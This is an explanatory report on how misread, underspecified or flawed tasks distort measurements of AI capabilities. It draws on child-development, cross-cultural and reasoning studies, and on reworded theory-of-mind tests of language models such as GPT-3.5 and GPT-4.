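# Misread and badly specified tasks as sources of error in measuring AI capabilities

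## Why failing a task does not show that a skill is missing

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The systems in this report are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and that people operate by typing instructions, called prompts. To run an evaluation, researchers write a set of tasks, give each one to the model as a prompt, grade the answers, usually with a program, and report the share that pass. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model passes a problem when its short answer exactly matches the stored one.

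People then use the share of passes to judge whether a model can do, for example, grade-school mathematics, but failing a task is only weak evidence that the skill is missing. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have taken the task to ask for something else, the text may have left out something the grader required, the answer format may have been awkward, or the task may have had no solution. All of these produce the same score of zero. Researchers try to tell them apart by rewording tasks, changing the answer format, checking separately whether the model understood the question, auditing the questions, and reading records of what the model did.

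Philosophers have long favored a conditional account of ability, on which someone can do a thing if they would succeed when trying to do it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this account to models. They say a model can do X if, under some conditions (such as a particular prompt wording or sampling method), it reliably succeeds across many tasks whenever it tries to do X. A model counts as trying when its output is best explained as directed at X, which assumes nothing about intentions. A model that misread the task was not trying to do X, so its failure does not count against the claim that it can do X. Their protocol discards such outputs, along with accidental passes, and measures the success rate among the rest.

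Finding out whether an output was directed at X takes an experiment. If a model is adding when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that took both wordings to ask for the product would answer 782 and pass both checks, so the tester also needs a change that distinguishes the two readings, such as 24 + 33, which has the same sum but a product of 792. Harding and Sharadin discuss a known problem with their analysis. Training might suppress hate speech so thoroughly that no prompt could elicit it, and "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of the model, though it seems to have lost the ability. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) finds that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed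 when trying, share some problems with the old conditional. For misreading, the problem matters little as long as some wording gets the model to attempt the intended task. If no wording does, the claim that the model could do the task if it understood the question is empty.

### Four links between a skill and a recorded success

Success on a task depends on four links, and a break in any of them causes a failure. The rates in the table are invented.

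| Link | Rate | Failure at this link | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable as stated | 0.95 | Impossible or underspecified task | The grading program looks for a function called "total", a name the text never mentions |
| The model reads it as intended | 0.90 | Misreading | The question asks for the cost per person, and the model correctly works out the cost for the group |
| The skill works | 0.80 | Failure of the skill | The model sets up the right multiplication and gets it wrong |
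| The grader accepts the answer | 0.95 | Format mismatch | The model answers "one half", and the grader accepts only "0.5" |

The product of the four rates is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.65. A model that has the skill on 80 tasks in 100 therefore scores about 65, and the score does not show what caused the 15-point difference.

The multiplication assumes that the links fail independently, but the effect of misreading on the score depends on which tasks the model misreads. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the model misreads 10 and lacks the skill for 20. If all 10 misread tasks are among the 20 it could not have solved anyway, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.72, and repairing the wording does not change it. If all 10 are among the 80 it could have solved, the score is 0.63, and repairing the wording raises it by nine points. If the failures are independent, the gain is seven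 points.

The first case is probably nearer to the truth for many tests, since long, complicated questions tend to be harder both to read and to solve. Someone who knows a field can also often work out what a badly worded question in it must mean. Correcting a score by dividing it by guessed rates for the other three links is therefore risky. In the case where misreading did not lower the score, that division turns the observed 0.72 into 0.89 for a model whose true figure is 0.80. To learn how much misreading lowers a score, someone has to fix the wording and run the test again.

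### Faulty tasks that raise scores

The problems described so far lower scores, but bad tasks can also raise them, because a run can end in a pass without going through the chain at all. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. They checked whether a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability, and whether a positive grade means the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten had flaws on the first check, and seven had flaws on the second. The airline part of τ-bench includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognize and reject. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time,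 passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without resolving any task.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, has the same effect. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. The training data need not contain the exact question, because a model can piece together an answer from similar text. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

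If four in ten failed runs of the earlier model, which scored 0.65, are marked as passes because of a grading defect, its reported score rises by 0.14 to 0.79, almost exactly the true rate of the skill. The score is right by accident, and fixing only one of the two faults would make it wrong. Evaluators risk this when they review failures and excuse the unfair ones without checking the passes as carefully, because the score can then only go up. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, a set of instructions for testing how well models carry out tasks on their own, acknowledges that evaluators who wrongly treat failures as spurious may overestimate what the model can do.

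### Constructs, and scores that measure something else

Designers of tests for humans call the skill or trait that a test is meant to measure its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about that construct. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to it. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or it can be too broad, so that scores also vary with things unrelated to the construct. The second threat is called construct-irrelevant variance, and it can shift scores in either direction. Irrelevant difficulty lowers some people's scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading and poor readers score badly even on material they know. Irrelevant easiness raises some people's scores, as when a clue in the question gives the answer away, or when some test-takers already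 know the passage in a reading test. In AI testing, misreading and format mismatch are forms of irrelevant difficulty, while contamination and the do-nothing agent are examples of irrelevant easiness.

The word "variance" suits tests for people, which mostly serve to compare them, so an obstacle that takes seven points off everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. Claims about AI are often absolute (this model cannot do that), and then a uniform loss matters just as much as an uneven one. Uneven losses distort both the ranking and the estimate of what each model can do. Suppose two models have the same skill rate of 0.80, but one reads 98% of the tasks as intended and the other 85%. With the remaining links as in the table, they score 0.71 and 0.61, and anyone reading the leaderboard would take that for a ten-point difference in skill.

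### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, what a creature does when someone tests it. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas a monolingual English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. In this report, "capability" means competence.

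Firestone argues that researchers comparing humans with machines had neglected the distinction, and that a fair comparison must allow for whatever keeps each side from showing what it knows. Doing so can reveal knowledge that a failure had hidden. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so poor hand control is a more likely explanation for the dropped toys. Allowing for such limits can also strengthen the evidence that a skill is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might have been the reason, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and his vocal tract could not explain that failure.

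Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers look for a shortcut behind a model's success but take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is a decent one, the wish not to treat machines as people. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some competence always shows that the competence is absent. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, so that the definition doesn't presuppose an answer to whether models "know" anything.

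They list three kinds of factor that can hide a skill. The first is task demands, which are difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the skill being tested. In their best example, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at grammatical agreement in sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

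A model can also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental model, filling the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big", at first favored "jars" but moved to the correct "glow sticks" when it could run more internal steps. The last factor is interference inside the network, where memorized answers can get in the way of a general method the model has already learned. Both factors belong to the third link of the chain and have nothing to do with misreading, so even when a task is sound and the model understands it, failure does not quite prove that the skill is missing.

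Any failure can be blamed on some hidden obstacle, and a claim that no failure can count against tells us little. Millière and Rathkopf treat both successes and failures as defeasible evidence and want each suspected obstacle tested, ideally by looking inside the model. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to fix in advance the test by which they discard outputs, and to be wary of crediting a skill when the model "tries" on only a narrow range of tasks. Both seem like the right sort of answer. Anyone can suggest an obstacle, so the explanation is justified only when somebody removes the obstacle and the score changes.

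### Is understanding the instruction part of the capability?

Suppose the text was clear and the model misread it anyway. Should that count against it? (An underspecified task is a different matter. There the text omits what the grader wants, and no amount of careful reading would supply it.)

One view is that failing a task because of its wording should still count as lacking the skill. A model in use has to work from instructions that ordinary people write, and one that can do the job only after an expert has rephrased the request can't, for most purposes, do the job. Liang and colleagues, who built the evaluation framework HELM, used the same style of prompt for every model they tested because they saw prompts as a form of user behavior, although they knew that tailored prompts would give better results. Zhu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to answers, and count it as a true failure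 when an agent ignores a format that the task states.

The opposing view is that a chemistry test should measure only chemistry. Harding and Sharadin reply to HELM that what a model can do is a separate question from what users can do with it, and that tests of what models can do should give each model the prompts that suit it best. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a task demand is merely an obstacle if it worsens performance and is conceptually independent of what the test is meant to measure.

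The disagreement is about the second half of that criterion. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or surpass average human performance at letter puzzles of the form "ABC goes to ABE, so MNO goes to what?" Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly without tools. Both sides accept that scores dropped, but they disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

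Messick saw that no general rule would settle such cases, and called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His most useful suggestion was to ask what the score is for. If a test serves only to predict how people will do in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, reading is a legitimate part of the score. But the same reading load distorts the score if someone quotes it as a measure of subject knowledge. Similarly, a company choosing a model to answer its customers' letters should count misreadings as failures. Someone asking whether a model could help make a weapon should not be much reassured by misreadings, since a determined user will rephrase the request. Harding and Sharadin note that with harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. A later section discusses when rephrasing turns into helping the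 model.

### What benchmark builders check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically examined how much benchmark builders take this into account. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 (from 2020 for three of the conferences). A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its authors concluded.

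Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32.4% made a comparison with human performance, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact match, and 21.1% required structured output such as JSON, a strict data format that can be difficult to produce in itself. Bean and colleagues also warn that complex instructions may hurt weaker models disproportionately, as in the invented example of two models with equal skill and a ten-point gap. They recommend testing the side skills separately, allowing retries so that formatting errors are not mistaken for failures at the task, and checking whether failures correlate with something other than the construct.

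These figures describe what authors wrote about their benchmarks. The reviewers did not rerun any tests, so the figures can't show how many points any model lost to a bad instruction. Agreement between reviewers was also only moderate. On the 46 papers that two people coded, it averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall pattern probably still holds, but the figures are less precise than their decimal places imply.

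Bean and colleagues' worked example of GSM8K shows how hard it can be to define what a benchmark measures, even one they consider generally valid. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of its problems to both "reading comprehension" and "logical reasoning". They regarded arithmetic as a possible confounder, so they gave their own model a calculator. By that account, a model that misreads a word problem has failed at part of what GSM8K measures. But when someone cites the score as evidence about logical reasoning alone, the same misreading becomes an irrelevant source of difficulty.

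## Reworded tasks in studies of children and of different cultures

Psychologists argued about misread tasks for decades before anyone tested a language model. Their longest argument concerns the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's claim that young children lack certain rules of logic. One is conservation, the rule that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes.

In Piaget's number task, an experimenter lays out two equally long rows of counters, with the counters paired one to one across the rows. The experimenter asks whether one row has more or both have the same number, and the child says they are the same. Then the experimenter pushes the counters in one row closer together as the child watches, and asks again. Many young children now say that one row has more. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, writes that children of five or younger look remarkably inept on standard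 tests like this one, while children of seven or eight perform much as adults do. Piaget thought the younger children judge by how things look.

### The naughty bear

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the experimenter's behavior was misleading the children. For *Conservation accidents* (1975), they tested 80 children, aged four years two months to six years three months, on conservation of number and length. The materials were either rearranged deliberately by the experimenter, as Piaget had done, or disturbed by a "naughty" teddy bear, apparently by accident. Fifty children conserved when the change seemed accidental, and 13 did when it was deliberate.

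Danovitch and Noles, psychologists at the University of Louisville, give a script for the task. The experimenter introduces the bear, warns that he sometimes escapes from his box and spoils the game, sets out four red and four blue counters, and asks the usual question. The experimenter then acts surprised, uses the bear's paws to push one row together, has the child put the bear back in the box, and repeats the question word for word. The analysis leaves out any child who answered incorrectly before the counters moved. When researchers ran this with 20 children aged four to six, 12% of answers were correct in the deliberate version and 62% in the accidental one. The sample was small, but the gap was about as wide as in the original study.

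A child might misread the standard task in two ways. An adult who shortens a row on purpose and then asks which row has more may seem to be asking about length. An adult who repeats a question after hearing the answer may also seem to be hinting that the answer was wrong. When the bear shortens the row instead, the child no longer has the same reason to think the question is about length. The adult still asks twice, but now has an innocent reason to, since the bear has just interfered with the game.

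Danovitch and Noles count such assumptions about the experimenter among the task demands of Piaget's test. Martin Orne proposed a closely related idea in 1962, before the bear study. Writing about adults, he argued that people in experiments try to work out what the experimenter wants and then supply it. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics".

Later work supports the idea that repetition itself can change an answer. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions*, found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to switch when the questioner seemed to know the right answer than when the questioner seemed ignorant. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children aged five, seven and nine watched a 15-minute live presentation, and a week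 later an interviewer asked them 20 questions, three times each. The children changed their answers more often when they could not have known the answer. If conservation is similar, children who change their answer when an adult asks twice are probably unsure about conservation, rather than secure conservers who misunderstood.

### Asking the question once

In 1974, Susan Rose and Marion Blank tested the effect of repeating the question by not asking it before the change. Six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when the experimenter asked only once, according to a summary by ShortCutsTV (2011), a publisher of teaching materials.

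A child who answers one question correctly might be guessing, or might like to say "the same". Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant addressed this in a larger 1984 study of 252 children aged about five to eight. Each child did 12 trials with counters, modeling clay and liquid. One group got Piaget's two questions, and another got only the question after the change. A third group, the control, saw only the final arrangement and answered one question about it, so they had to judge by appearance alone. The table gives the average number of errors out of 12.

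| Age group | Two questions | One question | Final arrangement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Children who heard one question made fewer errors than those who heard two, so repeating the question caused some of the errors. They also did better than the control group, who heard one question but had not seen the materials before the change, so asking only once does not fully explain their success. They must have been using what they had seen before the change, which is what conservation requires.

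The table also shows that the repeated question explains little of the children's failure. Dropping the first question reduced five-year-olds' errors by 1.2, but on the standard task six-year-olds made 2.8 fewer errors than five-year-olds. Five-year-olds still failed more than half of the trials in the easier version. Piaget's task exaggerated young children's incapacity, but most of the difference between five-year-olds and eight-year-olds remains when the first question is dropped.

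*Conservation without Conversation Revisited* (Wheldall and Benner, 1993) describes earlier experiments by Wheldall and Poborca in which more young children passed a nonverbal test of liquid conservation than passed the usual spoken one. This is consistent with some children misunderstanding the spoken question, although a nonverbal test can differ from a spoken one in more than its wording.

### Did the bear distract the children?

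A child who is busy watching the naughty bear may pay no attention to the counters and then repeat the earlier answer, "the same". The child then gets credit for conservation without having thought about it. Asking a single question avoids this problem.

In 1986, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested whether the bear merely clears up a misunderstanding. In some of their trials, a counter was actually added or taken away, so "the same" was the wrong answer. If the bear only cleared up a misunderstanding, children should have done at least as well with him as without him on these trials, but they did worse. The bear helped only when the right response was to ignore what had happened.

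So some of the 50 children who passed in McGarrigle and Donaldson's study probably did so for the wrong reason, and the jump from 13 to 50 is a poor estimate of how many children Piaget's wording had misled. Samuel and Bryant's smaller effect is more believable, because they used a control group to check for success without understanding. Danovitch and Noles point out that children of this age still had some difficulty even with the bear.

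### Where will she look first?

A similar dispute arose over false-belief tasks, which researchers now also give to language models. In these tasks, a character believes something untrue, and the child must say what the character thinks or will do. In the usual version, Sally puts away some chocolate and leaves, someone moves it while she is gone, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to where the chocolate really is, while most five-year-olds point to where Sally left it.

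Bloom and German (2000) list what the task requires besides an understanding of belief. The child has to remember where the chocolate was and where it is now, and has to realize that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie suspected in 1991 that three-year-olds answer wrongly because they take the question to mean "Where will she have to look to find it?" They told children short stories about a character searching for a pet, and added the word "first" for some children, asking where the character would look *first*. Three-year-olds did considerably better with the extra word.

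The word "first" could be a hint. It suggests that the first search will fail, so a child could answer correctly by naming whichever place doesn't contain the pet. In 1999, Luca Surian and Alan Leslie put the question to typical three-year-olds and to autistic children, and the word helped the three-year-olds but not the autistic children. This is some evidence against the hint explanation, because a word that gave the answer away to anyone who heard it should have helped both groups.

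Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006), who include Siegal, offer a rival explanation in which children don't misread the question. They think that children tend to assume other people's beliefs are true, and must resist this tendency to pick out the false one. On their account, "first" makes the false belief easier to select. They cite experiments in which older children who pass the standard task make mistakes when this kind of demand is increased, though they presumably understand the question. On both explanations, three-year-olds are more capable than the standard task shows. The improvement alone can't settle what holds them back, because both explanations predict it.

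Changing the whole task can produce much larger gains, which are also harder to interpret. Francesca Happé and Eva Loth had a character return to a box, unaware that someone had swapped its contents, and announce that there was "a modi" inside. To work out which object the word meant, the child had to use the character's false belief. *Tracking speakers' false beliefs* reports that 87% of children aged three to five chose the right object, while only 36% could predict where a character with a false belief would look in the standard task. The same gap appeared at first in the paper's own experiments, but it disappeared when the two tasks were matched for how strongly they drew attention to the real object and how much they engaged the child. The 51-point gap had come from those differences, and children do not understand beliefs any earlier when they are learning words.

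Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 false-belief studies in 2001. Several changes to the task raised scores, but children moved from below chance to above it as they got older in both easy and hard versions. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding really does change. Yazdi and colleagues reply that a growing ability to resist the wrong answer could produce the same curve. That is still a reasonable position, but the pooled results count against the simpler claim that three-year-olds know everything five-year-olds know and only misunderstand the question.

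### Sorting and reasoning across cultures

Researchers who took tests from one culture to another had less reason to assume that people would read them as intended. The best-known story comes from Liberia, where the American psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues worked with the Kpelle, a rice-farming people. Shields (2008), in *How Would a Fool Do It?*, quotes Malcolm Gladwell's version from the *New Yorker*. The researchers gave Kpelle villagers a basket of food, tools, containers and clothing to sort into categories. The villagers paired things by use, such as a potato with the knife that cuts it, and said a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, the villagers immediately sorted everything into the expected categories.

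This story is poorly documented. Writers usually trace it to a 1975 chapter by Joseph Glick, one of Cole's collaborators, who tells it as an anecdote and doesn't say how many people switched. Some details have also changed in the retelling, such as the food paired with the knife, which is an orange in Glick's version. The episode may well have happened as described. If so, it shows that at least one person who sorted "wrongly" could sort the other way, but not how common that was.

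In a study described in Cole and Scribner's *Culture and Thought* (1974), Sylvia Scribner asked Kpelle adults and children to sort 25 familiar objects into groups that "go together", with at least three objects in each, and to keep sorting until they produced the same groups twice in a row. High-school students sorted almost entirely by category. Unschooled adults who had paid jobs or lived in a village on a road also sorted mostly by category, but unschooled farmers in a village five hours from the nearest road did so much less. When Scribner asked for reasons, 70% of these farmers gave arbitrary ones, such as "I like them this way". Overall, the unschooled adults sorted as well as schoolchildren aged 10 to 14, or better, but explained their groups much less well, so a tester who graded only the explanations would have concluded that they couldn't classify.

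An instruction to group similar things also doesn't specify which similarities count. Cole and Donald Sharp gave people in Yucatán, Mexico, cards that differed in color, shape and number, and asked them to make piles of cards that were alike "in some way", without explaining what that meant. They accepted any of the three rules, but only 17% of first-graders used one consistently, against 84% of sixth-graders. Cole and Sharp then asked them to sort the cards a different way, to find out whether the first choice was only a preference. Only one of 32 first-graders found another rule, compared with 60% of the sixth-graders, so preference doesn't explain the youngest children's results.

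But their difficulty may have been with cards. Irwin and McLaughlin gave a similar task to farmers of another Liberian people, the Mano, once with cards and once with bowls of rice that differed in bowl size, type of grain and whether the rice was polished. Unschooled adults were worse than schoolchildren at finding a second way to sort the cards, but with the rice they did about as well as the schoolchildren had done with the cards. Cole and Scribner note that the rice was more familiar than the printed shapes and was also a real object rather than a picture, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. In a separate memory test, reported in *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, Scribner (1974) found that all the groups used their own way of sorting the material to organize what they recalled, including people who had ignored the expected categories.

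The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had met the same problem with logic in the early 1930s, when he interviewed peasants in Central Asia. He told them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what color the bears there are. Many unschooled peasants wouldn't answer. They said they had never been there, or that he should ask someone who had. Luria concluded that reasoning from premises alone depends on schooling and on new forms of social life.

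The peasants might instead have understood the problem as an ordinary question about bears, in which case declining to answer is sensible and honest. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) got similar replies among the Kpelle. They told one man that Spider and Black Deer always eat together and that Spider is eating, then asked whether Black Deer was eating. He objected that he had not been there.

In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested the idea by giving syllogisms with unfamiliar premises to Brazilian adults with little or no schooling. The adults reasoned more accurately when the premises were presented as facts about another planet. Since this setting encourages people to accept the premises but gives no hint about what follows from them, the improvement is good evidence that some of the failures came from misreading the task. Schooling may still make a difference, because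 it may teach people to accept a stranger's premises and answer from them alone.

### What "probable" means in the Linda problem

Educated adults may misread questions too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, and thought people were judging how well each description resembled Linda.

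Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 1999 that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence". Linda's description is irrelevant on the mathematical reading, but people normally expect what they are told to be relevant. A reader who assumes that the description matters will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it matter. In a 1988 experiment by Klaus Fiedler, 91% of people made the error with the usual wording. When Fiedler instead asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each statement, 22% made it.

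That seems like strong support, but Fiedler's version both removes the ambiguous word and invites people to picture a group of bank tellers with a smaller group of feminists inside it, which is most of the solution. A bet is a cleaner test, since it pays only if the statement is true, however plausible it sounds. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. They had also considered that people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", but 57% still made the error with the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Ashley Sides and colleagues used bets again in 2002, and the fallacy persisted.

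The percentages come from different groups of people, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the fall from 85% to 56% suggests that wording accounts for a fair part of the original result, and what remains is too large to attribute to the word "probable".

### What failing a hard version and passing an easy one can show

One caution psychologists drew from these disputes is that failing a hard version of a task does not show that a skill is absent, because something else in the task may have stopped the person. Danovitch and Noles give the example of a spatial ability test in which children copy a picture with blocks. A child with clumsy hands will fail it, so they suggest instead showing pictures of block arrangements and asking which two match.

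Passing an easy version does not show that the skill is present, either. The picture test could be easier because it no longer needs steady hands, or because a child can match two pictures by one noticeable block without working out the arrangement. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester needs items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as two pictures that share the noticeable block but differ elsewhere. Moore and Frye's missing counter was an item of this kind for the bear task.

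## Reworded theory-of-mind tests for language models

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel, and psychologists usually test it with false-belief tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that the newest language models at the time could solve most of these tasks. Other researchers then changed the stories in the tasks slightly, and the models failed. After the changed stories were altered again, one of the models mostly passed. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are long out of date, but people still disagree about how to interpret such failures.

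### A bag of popcorn with the wrong label

Kosinski used two kinds of story. In the unexpected-contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, doesn't look inside, and reads the label. The solver knows the bag contains popcorn but has to say that Sam expects chocolate. The unexpected-transfer task is a written version of the Sally story psychologists tell children. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes home wanting to play with it. The solver has to say that John will look in the basket.

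The models completed sentences about these stories, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", rather than answering questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can measure how probable each answer is. The models also completed a second sentence, in which Sam opens the bag and sees what is in it, as a check that they had followed the story. An OpenAI model from November 2022, called davinci-003 or GPT-3.5, assigned a probability of 100% to "popcorn" on the check and 99% to "chocolate" on the belief sentence. It solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the paper, which compared its performance to that of nine-year-old children.

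### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took one story of each kind and changed it in four ways, each of which should remove the character's false belief. The model and the method stayed the same. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the old answer, which is "chocolate" for the bag and the cat's first location for the transfer story. The last column gives this probability for a second sentence, about what Sam loves eating (she is delighted to have found the bag) or where the character will look for the cat.

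| Alteration | Old answer, belief sentence | Old answer, second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
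| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The sentence is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In the transparent-bag test, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "chocolate" on the sentence about Sam's belief, but correctly favored "popcorn", with 58%, on the sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman first reported that the model got both wrong, but later corrected this. The original prompt had an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", a typing slip that no human reader would notice, and this was enough to put "chocolate" ahead on the second sentence, with 53%.

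Some of the altered stories also lack a clear correct answer. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she doesn't know what it contains, so neither snack correctly completes "She believes that the bag is full of". In the story with the phone call, Mark tells John about the move, but the text still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful reader could be unsure what John believes.

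Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized a table, and nobody should report that it multiplies with 99% accuracy. This argument is fair when the harder question requires only the skill being tested, as multiplying larger numbers does. But a question about a transparent bag also requires the solver to work out what follows from transparency, and most of the later dispute is about whether that is part of theory of mind.

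### Stories in which the character is right

Every story in Kosinski's first set contained a false belief, so a model could get full marks by always answering that the character was wrong. Shapira, Levy and colleagues fixed this in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) by adding versions in which the container's label was correct, along with up to four alterations of each story modeled on Ullman's. They tested 15 models on the resulting 183 questions and on several other tests of social reasoning. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and they concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities but relied on shallow heuristics.

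Kosinski revised the paper in response to criticism. The new version has 40 tasks, and each false-belief story comes with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn story, for example, Sam looks into the bag, or the label is right, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. All four stories also appear with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 sentences right, two for each of the eight stories. Under these rules, davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 20% and GPT-4's from 95% to 75%. GPT-4's new score is about what six-year-olds achieve on ordinary false-belief tasks, which are usually scored more leniently.

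The scoring could explain much of davinci-003's fall to 20%, so the fall doesn't prove that the model had been using a trick. Revising the false-belief stories lowered its score to 60%, and adding the true-belief stories lowered it to 20%. Suppose a model gets each sentence right 88% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get all four sentences of a false-belief story and its swapped version right 60% of the time, but all 16 sentences only 13% of the time. So if the 60% score required four correct sentences, requiring 16 could by itself explain a drop to 20%.

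GPT-4 also passed a test very like one of Ullman's alterations. When the cousin told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 gave "popcorn" a probability of 99.6%, whereas GPT-3.5 had given "chocolate" 97% after the friend's warning. GPT-4 was a better model, but the order of events also differed. The friend speaks before Sam reads the label and the cousin calls afterwards, and Ullman had noticed that a label at the end of the story strongly affected GPT-3.5. The two results can't be compared without a version that changes only the order.

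In reply to Ullman, Kosinski points out that the eight alterations came from only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures doesn't show how often a model succeeds. He also compares GPT-3.5, which may not have understood transparency, to poor children who failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know what a "regatta" was.

### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

The best evidence that a wording hid a skill comes from a different test, which covers faux pas. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model Llama 2 with human volunteers on five tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about misleading or indirect speech, and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat the people on everything except faux pas. Llama 2 did worse than the people on irony, hints and the stories,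 but it beat them on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one of its runs.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just hung new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." The score depends on a question about whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, but it often answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349 responses to this question, only two said that the character did know.

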